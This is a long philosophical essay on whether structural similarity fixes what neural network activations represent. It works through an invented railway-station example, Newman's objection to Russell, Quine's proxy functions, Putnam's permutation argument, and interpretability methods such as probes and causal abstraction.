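# Whether structural fit determines what a neural network represents only up to isomorphism

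## Structures, targets and what a match between them leaves open

Structural accounts of representation hold that one thing can stand for another because the two have the same structure. The usual example is a street map, whose points are arranged roughly as the junctions are in the town, so a visitor can use distances on the map to find the way. Philosophers have long applied this idea to minds and brains. It now also appears in research on artificial neural networks, because trained networks often contain internal states whose relations to one another mirror those among colours, cities or dates. But a map that fits one town fits anything else with the same layout equally well.

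The vehicle is whatever does the representing. On the map, it is an inked point. In a network, it is usually an activation vector, the list of numbers that a layer produces for a given input, but it can also be a direction in the space of such lists. The target is the thing or domain in the world that the vehicles represent. The content is what would have to be true of the target for the vehicles to be accurate. If the council closes a street after the map is printed, the target is still the same town, but the map is wrong because its content includes an open street that the town no longer has.

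Engineers can often do without these distinctions. Landau and Keren (2026) point out in *The Concept of Representation in ML* that "representation" in machine learning usually means any internal encoding of data that a model can compute with. Philosophers of mind also want to know what makes the encoding about one thing and not another, and Landau and Keren argue that structural similarity does not settle that.

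### Structure, isomorphism, automorphism

In logic and set theory, a structure is a set of items U with specified relations R on them, written ⟨U, R⟩. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Representation* explains that all that matters is how many items there are and which of them each relation holds between. If Ann is taller than Bo and Bo is taller than Cy, the relation "taller than" is the list of ordered pairs (Ann, Bo), (Ann, Cy), (Bo, Cy). Three stones of different weights, related by "heavier than", give a list with the same pattern.

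An isomorphism is a one-to-one pairing f of the items of two structures that preserves every specified relation in both directions. This means that R holds between x and y if and only if the corresponding relation R′ holds between f(x) and f(y). For example, three people ordered by height can be paired with three stones ordered by weight in six ways. The only isomorphism among these pairs the tallest person with the heaviest stone, the second tallest with the second heaviest, and the shortest with the lightest.

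An automorphism is an isomorphism of a structure with itself. Every structure has the trivial one, which leaves each item in place, and the ranking of the three people by height has no other. But suppose the three sit on a bench in the order Ann, Bo, Cy, and the only relation is "sits next to". Then swapping Ann and Cy is a nontrivial automorphism, because both still sit next to Bo.

Here, an interpretation assigns vehicles to items in a target, and relations among the vehicles to relations in the target. Structural fit is the degree to which the assignment preserves the relations, and a perfect fit is an isomorphism. Many philosophers require only a weaker match. Artiga, in *Understanding Structural Representations*, uses homomorphism, which allows two vehicles to share one item. This makes sense for systems with redundant parts, but it does not reduce the number of matches, since every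 isomorphism is also a homomorphism.

### Reading a structure off a network

A layer with n units produces n numbers for each input. These numbers form an activation vector, which can be treated as a point in n-dimensional space that lies nearer to some points than to others. For example, when a language model is given the words "violet", "turquoise" and "olive", the layer produces three points with three distances between them.

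Neuroscientists already had a method for working with such distances, called representational similarity analysis. It starts from a square table with one row and one column per stimulus. *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis* describes the basic version, in which each cell holds the dissimilarity between the activity patterns for two stimuli, and the diagonal is zero. Researchers then correlate two such tables to see how similarly two systems arrange the same stimuli. The method is attractive because they don't have to work out which neuron in one brain corresponds to which neuron in another, or to which unit in a computer model. Kriegeskorte and Kievit (2013), in *Representational geometry*, call this the "representational dissimilarity trick".

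The comparison still depends on labeled rows. The researcher knows which input produced which pattern and uses this to list the stimuli in the same order in both tables. So the correlation tests a pairing the researcher already had.

*Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (Williams, 2025) describes a typical result, in which Abdou and colleagues compared the activations that colour words produced in three language models with CIELAB, a three-dimensional coordinate scheme for colours. The match between the two arrangements was modest, but closer than chance would explain.

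The other common tool is the linear probe, a linear function that a researcher trains to predict some property from a model's activations. To predict a single number, such as a position along a line, the probe computes ŷ = w·h + b, where h is the activation vector and training adjusts the weights w and the constant b. Researchers usually score the probe on inputs held back from training, using R², the share of the variation in the true values that the predictions account for. *Cognitive Maps in Language Models* (2025) reports probes that recover the x and y coordinates of points on a grid from a model's late layers. The weight vectors for x and y were nearly at right angles, like the axes of the grid.

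Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, recovered something closer to a whole map. They studied a transformer (the type of network behind current language models) trained on random walks through Manhattan, each given as an origin, a destination and a string of turns. From its activations they could decode 99.6% of the intersections with at least 90% accuracy. They also tested for the streets, using a probe that was given the model's state and a legal move. At intersections held out of its training, the probe identified the correct next intersection 89.2% of the time. In the terms above, they found both the items (intersections) and a relation between them (streets).

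Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, argues that a probe score means little until one knows its floor, the score that simple features of the input would reach alone. Garg re-examined four influential probing studies of language models, one of them on geography, and found that some of their claims survive this comparison while the input text largely explains others. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) shows how this can happen with geography. It examines static word vectors, which give each word one fixed list of numbers regardless of the sentence around it. Even in these vectors, the names of eastern places lie closer to British spellings such as "learnt", and the names of western places lie closer to words like "ucla" and "purdue". The similarity between a place's name and a single such word can correlate with the place's coordinates at up to 0.45, although the word states no coordinate.

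A better baseline would help with that problem, but it would not remove a further limit. Suppose w·h + b predicts how many kilometres along a railway line a station lies. If a set of years has the same spacing as the stations, w·h + (b + 1900) predicts the years with exactly the same errors. If the line is L kilometres long, −w·h + (L − b) predicts the distance from the other end, again with errors of the same size. R² is identical in all three cases, and a paper reports whichever one the researcher chose to train the probe on.

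### Is fit enough?

The strong form of the structural view holds that a set of vehicles represents a target if and only if the two are isomorphic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this as the most basic structuralist account of scientific models and notes that few people have explicitly defended it. Robert Cummins defended it in the philosophy of mind. Johnson (2002), in *Structural Semantics*, examines Cummins's theory and defends a related one in which a homomorphism is enough.

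Cummins accepted that, on this view, representational content "is never unique". This did not worry Cummins much, because the theory explains success and failure by comparing a representation's content with its target, and the function of the mechanism that produces the representation, rather than isomorphism, selects that target. So even the best-known defence of the strong form relies on something besides isomorphism to explain behaviour.

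The strong form is still appealing. *Unambiguous Representations in Neural Networks* (2025) starts from the idea that a brain state of seeing a red square could not equally well be a state of seeing a green triangle, whereas a string of bits can mean anything, depending on the decoder. If nothing outside the brain determines what the state is about, something inside must, and relational structure is a natural candidate. The paper cites structuralist theories of consciousness for the suggestion that the geometry of neural relations could directly determine what a state represents.

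The strong form faces two objections. A swinging pendulum and a certain electric circuit have the same mathematical structure, to use an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, so isomorphism cannot determine which of them a model represents. And if representing a thing requires a perfect match with it, the map with the closed street fails to represent the town at all, instead of representing it inaccurately.

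Most defenders therefore hold a moderate view, in which structural fit is one condition for representation among others. Artiga lists Chris Swoyer, Gerard O'Brien and Jon Opie, William Ramsey, Paweł Gładziejewski and Marcin Miłkowski, and Nicholas Shea among them. They disagree about what the other conditions are, though Williams finds broad agreement that the system must exploit the match, meaning roughly that its success at some task depends on the match. For scientific models, a simpler condition is that a scientist uses the model to represent a particular system, which works well for a model of a pendulum. This condition is less helpful for a network's activations, unless the researcher who inspects them can decide what they represent.

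### Five stations and their rivals

A small invented case makes the problem exact. A railway line has five stations, A to E, at kilometres 0, 1, 3, 7 and 12. A network contains five activation vectors whose mutual distances, in some fixed unit, are the same as the distances between the stations:

| km | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | – | 1 | 3 | 7 | 12 |
| **B** | | – | 2 | 6 | 11 |
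| **C** | | | – | 4 | 9 |
| **D** | | | | – | 5 |
| **E** | | | | | – |

Because all ten distances are different, only one of the 120 (5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1) ways to pair the five vehicles with the five stations preserves the distances in kilometres. Only A and E are 12 km apart, so the two vehicles at distance 12 must go to A and E, in one order or the other. Only A and B are 1 km apart, so the two vehicles at distance 1 must go to A and B. The vehicle that belongs to both pairs must therefore go to A, which also settles B and E. The remaining two vehicles go to C and D according to their distances from the vehicle at A.

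The table doesn't show that the vectors stand for these stations, or that distance between vectors stands for distance along the track. Someone who already knew both facts could work out everything else.

Without the first, other subject matters can fit as well as the stations do. The years 1900, 1901, 1903, 1907 and 1912 produce the same table, with years in place of kilometres. An alternative like this, drawn from a different subject matter, is an other-domain rival. Williams raises a more plausible one. The ways people use colour words may have the same structure as the relations among colours. If so, a model whose states match the structure of the word use will match the colours as a by-product.

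Now suppose we keep the stations but take away the second piece of knowledge. We can then swap the vehicles paired with A and C. Measured in kilometres, this spoils the fit for six of the ten pairs. We can restore it by defining a new "distance" between any two stations as the distance between the vehicles now paired with them. B and C, which are 2 km apart, are 1 apart on the new measure, and the fit is perfect again. The new measure is a carried-over relation, one that exists on the stations only because someone copied it across a pairing, and the interpretation that relies on it is a shuffled rival. Each of the 119 alternatives to the original pairing yields such a rival. The mathematician Max Newman published the general version of this construction in 1928. It is hard to say what rule the copied measure breaks, although most people's first reaction is that it is a cheat.

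The last kind of rival interpretation keeps the same subject and uses the real distances between stations, not copied ones. It requires a target with a nontrivial automorphism, which the five-station line lacks. Suppose instead that a line has four stations, at kilometres 0, 2, 5 and 7. The distances between them are 2, 2, 3, 5, 5 and 7 kilometres, and reversing the line, so that kilometre x becomes kilometre 7 − x, preserves the distance between every pair. Two of the 24 possible pairings preserve the real distances. If one is the intended interpretation, the other is its mirror rival, and a target with more automorphisms has more such rivals. Adding "west of" to the relations does not obviously help, because something would then have to determine which direction along the row of vehicles counts as west.

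Johnson retells a mechanical example from Cummins that makes much the same point. A toy car steers through a maze using a card with a jagged slit, and each bend in the slit turns the wheels. If the card is inserted upside down, the slit still matches the path bend for bend, but with left and right swapped, so the car can't get through the maze.

The distances among the vehicles are the same whether the vehicles stand for stations or years, whether they stand for the stations in order or shuffled, and whether the line runs from west to east or from east to west. If one of these interpretations is correct, it remains open what besides structure makes it so.

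## Newman's objection that anything of the right size fits

Bertrand Russell ran into the problem of carried-over relations in *The Analysis of Matter* (1927), which sets out a theory of what people can know about the physical world. He argued that people know the qualities of their own percepts, which are events in their heads, but have to infer everything about the outside events that cause them. Votsis's *Is Structure Not Enough?* (2003) explains how the inference works. If similar causes have similar effects, percepts correspond roughly one to one with outside events, and the relations among the percepts mirror the relations among the events. A person can then "infer a great deal as to the structure of the physical world", but nothing about its intrinsic character. Russell used "the structure of a relation" to mean the class of all relations isomorphic to it. So someone who hears sounds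 of different loudness can know that some relation among the causes has the same pattern as "louder than", without knowing which relation it is.

Max Newman replied in 1928 that, on Russell's view, we know only that some relation with a certain structure holds among outside events. But as a matter of logic, any collection with enough members has a relation with that structure. So on Russell's view, we could discover nothing about the world except how many things it contains.

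### The theorem and the stations

Let S = ⟨U, R₁, …, Rₖ⟩ be a structure, and let V be any set with as many members as U. By Newman's theorem, there are relations on V that make V isomorphic to S.

To prove it, let f be any one-to-one pairing of U with V. For each relation Rᵢ on U, let Rᵢ′ be the relation on V that holds among y₁, …, yₙ if and only if Rᵢ holds among the items of U paired with them, f⁻¹(y₁), …, f⁻¹(yₙ). Then Rᵢ′ holds among f(x₁), …, f(xₙ) exactly when Rᵢ holds among x₁, …, xₙ, so f is an isomorphism. If V is larger than U, the same construction works on a subset of V the same size as U.

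The proof never mentions what the members of V are or how they were related beforehand. Each Rᵢ′ is a carried-over relation.

In the station example, U contains the five vehicles and V the five stations. Swapping A and C was one use of this recipe, which also works for every other pairing. Because the vehicles have no nontrivial automorphism, the 120 pairings produce 120 different measures of distance on the same five stations, one of which is distance in kilometres.

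There is no mathematical reason to reject the other 119. Each copies the distances among the vehicles and so keeps all their structural properties, including symmetry and the triangle inequality (going from A to C by way of B is never shorter than going directly). So "some distance measure on the stations matches the vehicles" is true in 120 ways. The same claim would be true of any five objects and false of four, so its truth depends only on the number of stations.

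### Restricting the relations

Newman foresaw several replies. One is to specify what kind of things the collection contains. Newman compares a group of people, some of whom are acquainted, with a diagram that has a dot for each person and a line between each pair who are acquainted. The two have the same structure, and anyone who knows that the items are people can rule out the dots. But this leaves all the other relations among the same people. In the station example, this reply would rule out the years but not the shuffled rivals.

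Another reply is to admit only real relations, not fictitious ones. Newman called a relation fictitious if its only property is that it holds between the things it does hold between, and the copied distances fit this description well. But on Russell's theory, nobody knows anything more than this about the real relations either. Russell also could not say that some relations are more important than others, unless importance was itself a basic, unanalysable feature of the world, which Newman thought absurd.

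Russell conceded the point in a letter to Newman. According to *The Allegory of Isomorphism* (Isaac, 2019), he suggested there that people might know the nature of at least one relation, "co-punctuality", which is roughly the overlap of events in space and time. This relation could hold among percepts and is itself perceptible.

Votsis thinks Russell conceded too easily to Newman. We know from arithmetic that 133 and 123 make 256, but someone who counts two piles of objects and finds 256 has still learned something about the piles. Similarly, set theory supplies every possible structure, but we need observation to learn which one the observed things actually have. This is a good defence of the measurements, because five activation vectors might not have had the distances in the station table, and finding that they do is a discovery. But Votsis accepts Newman's conclusion that structure never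 singles out one interpretation, and thinks realists must live with this, so his argument doesn't show that structure determines what the vectors represent.

Russell could not name the relations in the outside world, but someone who studies a network can name a relation, such as distance in kilometres, before looking at any activations. In *Structural Similarities Between Language Models and Neural Response Measurements*, Li, Karamolegkou and colleagues (2023) use this to answer Newman. They compared word vectors from three families of language models with brain scans of people reading or hearing the same words. They fitted a linear map between the two spaces, then looked for the model vectors nearest to each word's scan. In the best cases the right word was among the ten nearest about 25% of the time, compared with less than 1% by guessing. They argue that Newman's objection applies only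 to the claim that *some* relation matches, and that they had specified both relations in advance, as nearest neighbours in the model and in the scans. They note that Newman had proposed this remedy himself.

The reply shows that the researchers' finding isn't trivial, but they specified the relations themselves. If a network's states represent distance in kilometres and not one of the 119 copied measures, something about the network or its surroundings has to favour kilometres, and specifying the relation in a methods section isn't enough.

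Other replies base the restriction on facts about the world. Rudolf Carnap, who faced a similar worry in 1928, admitted only "founded" relations, which Isaac describes as natural relations that people can experience. David Lewis later argued that some relations are more natural than others and so more eligible to be meant. One could also require relations to have a causal role. The distance between two stations affects how long the train takes, while a copied distance affects nothing. If such distinctions are sound, they rule out the shuffled rivals. But structure alone then no longer determines what is represented, and Isaac says that Russell, Carnap and Lewis's followers all "capitulate to Newman". Naturalness also does little to rule out the years, since a gap of four years seems as natural as a gap of four kilometres.

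Li and colleagues suggest that structural similarity can ground content if the relations "do work for the system", a condition they trace to Carnap's 1928 book, *The Logical Structure of the World*. They read Carnap more loosely than Isaac, who mentions experience and naturalness but not use. The condition is attractive for networks because it excludes relations among activations that later layers ignore. But Newman's argument copies the structure onto the stations, and the condition only restricts relations inside the network. A network that makes heavy use of the distances between its vectors still matches all 120 measures, unless the work includes success at a task that depends on the actual stations. This stronger condition, exploitation, makes content depend on the task as well as on the structure.

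### Isaac's allegory

Isaac thinks Newman's objection rests on a confusion. Isaac calls the claim that a representation is isomorphic to its target "allegorical" because it operates on two levels, as *Animal Farm* is both a story about animals and an account of political power. At the formal level, there are two mathematical models, one of the vehicle and one of the target, and a mathematician can prove that they are isomorphic. At the theoretical level, the claim is that the target has some distinguished parts and relations, that parts and relations in the vehicle mirror them, and that there is a reason for the match, such as a mechanism that produces it. Newman's theorem shows that a matching model is easy to build, but it does not follow that the theoretical claim is easy to satisfy.

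An isomorphism claim makes sense only if the relations are settled first. For example, there are as many positive rational numbers as natural numbers, so one could copy the order of the natural numbers onto the rationals and declare the two isomorphic. This would not show that the rationals in their usual order are isomorphic to the natural numbers, because in that order there is always another rational between any two.

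Isaac's scientific example is David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel's work on cat vision in the late 1950s. They knew that the wiring from the eye carried some of the structure of a scene into the visual cortex, but not which features the cells there responded to. They tried spots of light and dark without success. Then a slide moved too far in the projector, a line swept across the cat's visual field, and a cell fired. The relevant features turned out to be edges moving at particular orientations. Hubel and Wiesel could not have stipulated this, because they had to find it among the features in causal contact with the cells.

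This answers the charge that such research is trivial, but it is less clear that it explains what determines content. Isaac denies that the distinguished relations have a special metaphysical status and says they are distinguished because investigators have already accepted them as candidates. No investigator sets up mental representations, so for these Isaac appeals to constraints from physiology, ecology and evolution. For a trained network, the constraints would presumably come from its architecture and training. In either case, the isomorphism matters only after something else has narrowed the list of relations, which is close to what Newman said.

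### Shuffling the labels

Studies of representational similarity routinely use a permutation test to check for accidental matches. The researcher correlates two tables of dissimilarities, for example one from a network and one from the world. They then shuffle the labels of one table, moving its rows and columns together, and compute the correlation again. After many shuffles, the p-value is the share of labellings that match at least as well as the original. A small p-value means the match is unlikely to be an accident of how the items were labelled.

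The station example has only 120 possible labellings, so we can try them all. Only the correct one gives a correlation of 1, so p = 1/120, or about 0.008. Newman's construction doesn't affect this result, because it would need a new table of station distances after every shuffle, and the test uses the same distances in kilometres throughout. Keeping the distances fixed in effect applies the reply that the relations must be specified beforehand.

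The test does not exclude every wrong pairing, though. If the researcher had mixed up A and B, which are only 1 km apart, the correlation would still be 0.98. Only the correct labelling does better, so p would be 2/120, or about 0.017, and the match would be significant by most journals' standards. On the symmetric line with stations at kilometres 0, 2, 5 and 7, the correct labelling and its mirror image both give a correlation of 1, so the p-value is 2/24, or about 0.083, even though the fit is perfect.

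The test is no help at all with an other-domain rival such as the years, because their table contains the same numbers.

### Any algorithm in any network

The relations discussed so far have been static, such as distances. One might hope that causal relations are harder to match, and much of mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out how networks compute their outputs, relies on this. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) proposes a common language for the field. On this approach, a simple algorithm describes a network if interventions on the algorithm's variables have the same effects as corresponding interventions on the network.

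The usual test is an interchange intervention. The researcher runs the network on one input but replaces part of its internal state with the corresponding part from a run on another input. If that part carries a certain variable of the algorithm, the network's output should match what the algorithm gives when that variable takes its value from the other input. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of trials in which the two outputs match. Because a variable may be spread over many neurons, the researcher first applies an alignment map, an invertible function that expresses a layer's activations in new coordinates. Most studies allow only linear maps, such as rotations.

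Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if any invertible map is allowed. They proved that every algorithm for a task then describes every network that meets five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as strings of text are.
- Different inputs always produce different activations in every layer.
- From every layer, some activation leads to each possible output.
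- The network is large enough to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one neuron per layer left over.
- The network solves the task.

The proof depends on countable inputs producing only countably many activation states, while a layer of real-valued neurons has uncountably many available. The map can therefore give each state that occurs a unique code in every new coordinate, so any single coordinate is enough to work out the algorithm's variables. Swapping coordinates between runs creates combinations that no input produces. The map sends each of these to an unused activation that makes the network give the output the algorithm requires. As in Newman's copying, the match is perfect because the map was built to produce that match.

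Sutter and colleagues also trained maps, because a proof that a map exists does not show that anyone can find it. Their first task was to compute (x₁ = x₂) = (x₃ = x₄), which is true when both pairs match or neither does. In a trained network, the accuracy of linear maps for algorithms that compute one or both of the inner equalities fell sharply in the third layer, while the accuracy of non-linear maps was nearly perfect in all layers. In an untrained network with random weights, the most complex map still reached over 80%.

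The next experiment used the Pythia language models, with 31 to 410 million parameters, and a task in which two people appear in a sentence, one of them gives something, and the model has to name the other. Non-linear maps aligned an algorithm for this task with randomly initialised models of every size, at 100% accuracy. These randomly initialised models cannot do the task, so the result goes beyond the theorem, which assumes that they can. Linear maps aligned the algorithm almost perfectly only with the fully trained 410-million-parameter model.

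However, one algorithm for the equality task, which copies the first item and computes the rest in a single step, stayed at about 50% with every kind of map. When the researchers cut the map's training data from 1,280,000 examples to 1,000, the algorithm passed 99% on those examples, which suggests that the map lacked the capacity for the larger set. A more telling failure came in the language task, where no map worked for the random 410-million-parameter model when the test sentences used names that were not in the map's training data. For the trained model, the non-linear map was still perfect and the linear one did reasonably well.

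Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, accept the theorem and place it in a line of triviality arguments that includes Hilary Putnam's claim that ordinary physical systems implement any simple automaton. They add no condition to rule out the strange maps. If implementing an algorithm means that interventions have the right effects, then a network with a strange map does implement it, and the map could even be used to control the network. But they deny that every true claim of this kind explains much. People usually want to know what a system will do with new inputs or after further training, and they cannot learn this from a map that fits only the cases already examined.

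Their example is a child who can judge whether two shapes match in the same way as two faces do. If the child has really learned to compare each pair and then compare the results, the child should be able to do the same with arrows pointing up and down. An algorithm supports predictions like this only if the system encodes it in a way that is native to how the system works. The experiment with new names fits this view, since it distinguished the trained model from the random one where accuracy on familiar names had not. Geiger and colleagues don't conclude that the right maps are always linear, and they expect the answer to vary with the system and the task. They also allow that claims about what a system represents depend partly on what people want to explain, which may disappoint anyone hoping to find a single fact about content inside the network.

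The account also assumes that inputs and outputs already have content. Geiger and colleagues assume that the child's input states stand for shapes and faces, and set aside how they come to do so. A state between input and output can then represent that two faces have the same expression. But if the inputs could equally well stand for something else, so could that state, even if the map generalises well.

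## Quine's proxy functions and Putnam's permutation argument

Newman copied a structure onto outside events. The American philosopher W. V. Quine did much the same with language, to ask what the words of a theory refer to. He used a proxy function, a rule that gives each object a stand-in, or proxy, and never gives two objects the same one. As Nimtz (2005) describes the procedure in *Reassessing Referential Indeterminacy*, we first choose the proxies, then reinterpret the language so that each name refers to the proxy of its old referent and each predicate applies to the proxies of the things it used to apply to.

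*Proxy Functions and Inscrutability of Reference* (Reynolds 1994) discusses a proxy function that sends London to Mount Everest, Everest to the moon, the moon to London, and everything else to itself. Under the reinterpretation, "London" refers to Everest, and "is foggy" applies to a thing if and only if it is the proxy of something foggy. So "London is foggy" is true if and only if Everest is the proxy of something foggy. Since Everest is the proxy of only London, the sentence is still true exactly when London is foggy.

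Quine treats relations as Newman does, carrying each one over from the old objects to their proxies. Longer sentences keep their truth values too. The truth of a sentence built with "not" or "and" depends only on the truth of its parts, and because each proxy stands in for exactly one object, a predicate that applied to everything still applies to everything.

Quine liked to use proxies that sound absurd. The name of a cat, "Tabitha", could refer to the universe minus Tabitha, provided that "is a cat" applies to anything that is the universe minus a cat. It could also refer to the set whose only member is Tabitha. In his best-known example, from 1960, a linguist hears a speaker of an unknown language say "gavagai" as a rabbit runs past, and cannot tell whether the word applies to rabbits or to undetached parts of rabbits. But as Nimtz points out, no proxy function maps rabbits to their parts,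 because one rabbit has many parts. To take the word as applying to rabbit parts, the linguist would also have to reinterpret words for counting and sameness. Proxy functions don't require this, which is one reason Quine came to prefer them.

Greimann (2021), in *Ontological Indifference of Theories and Semantic Primacy of Sentences*, traces the idea to an argument that Gottlob Frege published in 1893. We could take the number 5 to be Julius Caesar without making any sentence of arithmetic false, as long as we adjusted the rest of arithmetic to match. Quine extended this from numbers to everything: "Structure is what matters to a theory, and not the choice of its objects." He called the result the inscrutability of reference, though he later thought "indeterminacy" would have been a better word. He claimed that there is no fact about which objects a word refers to, so even a cleverer linguist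 could not discover one.

This conclusion depends on a philosophical assumption as well as on mathematics. *The price of inscrutability* (Williams 2008, not the Williams who discussed colour words) sets out the general form of such arguments. They assume, controversially, that a theory of meaning only has to assign the right values to whole sentences. They then show mathematically that many assignments of reference to individual words do this equally well.

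### Evidence about Everest

Quine also claimed that the swap preserves the links between sentences and experience, because people would go on assenting to each sentence in the same circumstances. Reynolds disputes this. A translator who adopts the new interpretation has to render "London is foggy" as something like "London's proxy is the proxy of a foggy place". Suppose London's proxy is Everest, and a speaker receives convincing evidence that Everest does not exist, together with the usual evidence of fog in London. The speaker would still assent to "London is foggy" but not to the translation. The two sentences have the same truth value, but different experiences would lead someone to accept them. They also differ in their logical consequences, since the translation implies that London has a proxy and the original does not.

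One could choose proxies that nobody doubts, such as numbers. Reynolds replies that, on Quine's own view, experience could in principle lead people to revise even mathematics. Using such proxies would also make the conclusion much weaker, from the claim that "London" could refer to anything to the claim that it refers either to London or to something whose existence no experience could call into question.

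This is a good objection to Quine, who thought that the evidence for a translation is all the evidence there is about reference. But Reynolds concedes that the difference in logical consequences would arise even if every object were its own proxy. No reference would have changed in that case, so this difference can't show that the new references are wrong. The difference in evidence depends on someone describing the proxy in words. Five activation vectors contain no description of Everest that anyone could stop believing, so the objection doesn't seem to apply to them.

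Speakers use some words in response to one particular part of the scene in front of them, and things in the scene cause them to say what they do. Nimtz argues that only rather exceptional proxy functions are compatible with these facts. If so, speakers' connection to their surroundings, rather than the structure of their theory, makes reference less indeterminate than Quine thought.

### Cats and cherries

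Keeping truth values is a weak requirement. People assent to "It's raining" on some occasions and not on others, so, as Nimtz says, a correct interpretation has to give each sentence the right truth conditions. On a common view, a sentence's truth conditions are its truth values in all possible situations. Quine's procedure as described so far concerns only truth values in the actual situation.

Hilary Putnam extended it in 1981, in *Reason, Truth and History*. He began with the sentence "A cat is on a mat" and defined two new words, cat* and mat*, whose application depends on what the world is like:

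| | Some cat is on a mat, and some cherry is on a tree | Some cat is on a mat, and no cherry is on a tree | No cat is on a mat |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Cats\* are** | cherries | cats | cherries |
| **Mats\* are** | trees | mats | quarks |
| **"A cat\* is on a mat\*"** | true | true | false |
| **"A cat is on a mat"** | true | true | false |

In the worlds in the left-hand column, "A cat* is on a mat*" is true if and only if a cherry is on a tree, and one is. In the middle column, the starred words apply to ordinary cats and mats, so the sentence has the same truth value as "A cat is on a mat". In the right-hand column, the starred sentence would require a cherry to be on a quark, which is impossible, and the ordinary sentence is false too. These columns cover every possible world, so the two sentences are true in exactly the same worlds. Our own world belongs to the left-hand column, so if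 we had only the truth conditions of this one sentence to go on, "cat" could apply to cherries and "mat" to trees.

The argument depends on reinterpreting two words at once so that the changes cancel out. Abbott and Hauser (1995), in *Realism, model theory, and linguistic semantics*, doubt that reinterpreting only one word would work. They also note a similar, smaller-scale effect in ordinary paraphrases. "Kim is taller than Sally" and "Sally is shorter than Kim" have the same truth conditions, although the corresponding words differ in meaning. People don't find this troubling, because other sentences reveal what "taller" and "shorter" mean.

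Other sentences would also change truth value if "cat" meant cat*. "Some cat has fur" is true, but "Some cherry has fur" is false. To save the interpretation, we would have to reinterpret "has fur", and then every other predicate that applies to cats or cherries. Putnam did this systematically in an appendix. For each possible world, he chose a permutation (a one-to-one reshuffling of the things in that world) and applied it to everything that each predicate is true of. The reshuffled world is isomorphic to the original, so the same sentences are true in it. Because he did this for every world, the truth conditions of every sentence should stay the same too.

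Quine accepted the indeterminacy his argument led to, but Putnam, as Abbott and Hauser explain, found it unacceptable and used it to attack a view he called metaphysical realism. On this view, a theory could agree with every possible observation and meet every other standard we have, and still be false. Putnam replied that we could always reinterpret the theory's predicates to make it true. A realist therefore has to explain what makes one interpretation correct, and Putnam argued that a causal theory of reference would be just more theory to reinterpret.

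### Where the theorem fails

The theorem in Putnam's appendix to *Reason, Truth and History* (1981) applies to any language whose basic vocabulary consists of predicates. If an interpretation makes at least one predicate true of some but not all things, or pairs of things, in some possible world, then there is a second interpretation that disagrees with the first but makes the same sentences true in every possible world.

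To prove it, Putnam selects a permutation that changes what the predicate is true of. This is easy for a predicate such as "is a cat", because we can swap a cat with something that isn't one. It may be impossible for a relation. Edward Keenan's counterexample is equality on a set with two members, a and b. Equality holds between a and a and between b and b, but not between a and b, so it meets Putnam's condition. The set has only two permutations, one that leaves both members in place and one that swaps them. Under either permutation, each member is still equal only to itself.

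A proof without permutations would not help. Barr (1997), in *Note on a Theorem of Putnam's*, gives four sentences that describe equality on this set completely, without using a symbol for equality:

- Everything has the relation to itself.
- If x has it to y, then y has it to x.
- If x has it to y and y has it to z, then x has it to z.
- For everything, there is something to which it does not have the relation.

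On a set of two, equality is the only relation that satisfies all of these. No other interpretation makes the same sentences true, so the theorem is false. Barr shows that equality causes the same problem on every finite set.

Barr then proves Putnam's claim for infinite sets by a different method. Permutations cannot change equality on an infinite set either, so Barr sorts the members into infinitely many groups and replaces "is equal to" with "is in the same group as". With whole numbers, for example, the groups could be 0 to 9, 10 to 19, and so on. In a language with no separate symbol for equality, every sentence has the same truth value under both interpretations. But the two relations are not isomorphic, because each number is equal only to itself and shares its group with nine others, so the proof does not establish a similar claim about structural fit.

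A permutation, then, provides a new interpretation of a set of predicates only if it changes at least one relation. Barr's analysis implies that, on any set of two or more things, only four two-place relations stay the same under every permutation: the relation that holds between all pairs, the one that holds between none, equality, and difference. Some permutation will change any other two-place relation, including distance along a railway.

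Some codes in neural networks have a structure that permutations can't change. In a one-hot code, each item has its own unit, which is 1 for that item and 0 for all the others. The vectors for any two items are √2 apart, so the distances show only that the items are different.

### The argument for networks

Quine and Putnam begin with sentences, which are true or false. A network's states need not come in that form. The vector for station C is not an assertion about C, and there is no list of accepted vectors for an interpretation to make true. A language model does produce sentences, and the permutation argument applies to their words as it does to anyone else's. But for the activations inside the model, something has to take the place of truth, and on a structural account the natural candidate is fit. The argument then goes as follows:

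1. Structural fit alone fixes the content of a set of vehicles, so interpretations that fit equally well are equally correct.
2. Isomorphism leaves fit unchanged: vehicles that fit one target fit every isomorphic target equally well.
3. Every target has a distinct isomorphic alternative.
4. Therefore, the content of the vehicles is fixed only up to isomorphism.

Some interpretations of a theory that count as rivals when the test is truth would not count when the test is structural fit, which is stricter. Isomorphic structures always make the same sentences true, but Barr's groups of ten show that two structures can agree on every sentence in a suitable language without being isomorphic.

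Mathematically, replacing a domain with an isomorphic one leaves fit unchanged. If one isomorphism pairs the vehicles with stations and another pairs the stations with years, their composition pairs the vehicles with years and preserves all the specified relations. Imperfect fits carry over too, just as a probe for kilometres can become a probe for years with errors of the same size.

A shuffled rival can allow for error in the same way as the intended interpretation if we follow Putnam and copy its distances from the target. If A and C trade places, we define the new distance between any two stations as the real distance in kilometres between the stations whose places they now occupy. The new distance from C to B is then the real distance from A to B, 1 km. If engineers later move station C to kilometre 4, the vehicles become inaccurate under both interpretations, by the same amounts. If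 we instead copied the distances from the vehicles, the fit would be perfect whatever the vehicles were like, and the network could never be wrong about anything. That seems a good reason to dismiss rivals built that way.

Whether every target has a distinct isomorphic alternative depends on which objects and relations the alternative may use. If it may use any objects, we can follow Quine and replace each station with the set that contains only that station, keeping the distances the same. (It is less clear that someone who says the vectors represent these sets really disagrees with someone who says they represent the stations.) If the alternative must consist of the same items with different relations, some targets have none, as Keenan's example shows. Suppose we have five one-hot vectors and five railway companies, and the only relation among the companies is "is a different company from".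 No permutation of the companies changes this relation, so none produces a distinct alternative.

This exception does not help anyone who wants structure to determine content. All 120 pairings of the vehicles with the companies fit perfectly without a carried-over relation, and each is a mirror rival of the others. They don't count as different interpretations under Putnam's theorem because it concerns a language with predicates but no names. The vehicles work like names, so it matters which company each one is paired with even when the relations stay the same.

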